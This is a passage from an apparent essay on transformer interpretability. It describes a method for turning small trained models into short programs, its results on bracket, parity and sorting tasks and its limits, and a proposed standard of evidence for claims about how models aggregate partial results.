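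1. Rewrite the model's weights as a program. Each line scores positions for attention, takes a weighted average, transforms the values at each position or contributes to the output. The program matches the model exactly if a linear operation can replace layer normalisation.
2. Remove every line that makes little difference to the output.
3. Replace the remaining learned matrices and functions with simple ones from a library where possible, such as "attend to the previous position".

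For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, the initial program would have over 16 million lines, and the final one has three. Huang and colleagues count the method as successful if the program and the model give the same answers at every position for at least 90% of inputs.

One of their shortest programs comes from a model trained on a single type of bracket, nested at most four deep. After each bracket, the model reports which symbols may come next. The program has four lines. The first takes a plain average over all the tokens so far, including a marker at the start, and the second turns this average into a decision. (The other two only produce the output.) After (() the average contains these shares:

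| Start marker | Opening brackets | Closing brackets |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 |

The share of opening brackets exceeds that of closing brackets by 1/4, the same as the start marker's share, so one bracket is open. The model allows another opening bracket if the difference is less than four times the marker's share, a closing bracket if the difference is positive, and the end of the string if it is zero. The marker occurs only once, so the model can infer the string's length from the marker's share. Like Redwood Research's bracket classifier, the model pools and then applies a test at each position, but it averages over prefixes instead of suffixes.

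Huang and colleagues trained small models on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. Their method usually succeeded where some model remained accurate on the longer strings:

| | Tasks | Accurate on longer strings | Converted into a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting or finding the majority | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 17 | 14 | 9 |

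The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. The best parity model was 94% accurate at the training lengths and 63% accurate on the longest strings, and the addition model reached only 50% even at the training lengths. The parity and addition failures are therefore weak evidence of how a transformer that had mastered either task would do it.

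Failure to convert a model into a short program is weak evidence that the model has no partial results. Huang and colleagues suggest that models which fail on longer strings use more entangled mechanisms that no short program can describe, but the conversion method may be the obstacle, because it only works if a linear operation can replace layer normalisation. It failed for this reason on five languages that the models had learned well, including brackets nested at most three deep, although it worked for depths of two, four and twelve. The method may be particularly unsuited to parity, because a linear replacement could not provide the amplification that Hahn and Rofin describe.

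Models can differ in their wiring and still run the same algorithm, which qualifies the lesson from the varied attention patterns. Huang and colleagues trained ten models to find the most frequent character, each from different random starting weights. After pruning, the models had seven different sets of connections, but all ten gave the same program. On another task, however, seven models that copied strings without repeated pairs of symbols gave four different programs.

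The 90% threshold is also lenient in the way that Zhang and colleagues criticise. If a model is right on 98% of inputs, a program can pass without reproducing any of the model's errors. A program extracted from the model's weights is better evidence than one written separately, but it would be stronger evidence if it also reproduced those errors.

Huang and colleagues trained the formal-language models to predict the permitted next symbols rather than to classify whole strings as valid or invalid. In preliminary experiments, models trained to classify strings had learned shortcuts on some languages, including nested brackets, even when the invalid examples were chosen to be difficult. The four-line program may therefore not describe a model trained only to classify strings. The researchers also have not applied the method to large language models, which they think are unlikely to reduce to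 one simple program, though parts of them might.

### The minimum evidence for piecewise aggregation

A convincing claim of piecewise aggregation needs at least three pieces of evidence. The first is a statement of a partial result that is specific enough to be proved false, such as "after layer 2, position 4 holds the parity of the first four bits".

The second is a targeted intervention that should change the verdict in a predicted way. In 10110100, the first four bits contain three 1s, so their parity is odd. Replacing the value at position 4 with the one from a string that begins with 1001 should flip the verdict, because 1001 has an even number of 1s. Replacing it with the value from a string that begins with 0100 should change nothing, because 0100 also has an odd number of 1s. The second swap is as important as the first, because an intervention that only damages the model could also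 flip the verdict. Refitting a probe after the swap can show whether a copy of the old value remains.

The third is a failure that researchers predict and then observe. If a three-layer model merges neighbouring stretches in a tree, it can cover only eight bits and should fail on longer strings, however few 1s they contain. If it instead counts the 1s and looks up the answer, it should fail on strings with more 1s than it saw in training. Researchers have to make the prediction first, because it is easy to find an explanation for errors after seeing them. Tang and colleagues met this standard with the removal tag.

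A model that makes almost no errors on ordinary test strings, like the bracket classifier, is harder to examine this way, so researchers have to construct strings that the competing mechanisms would classify differently.
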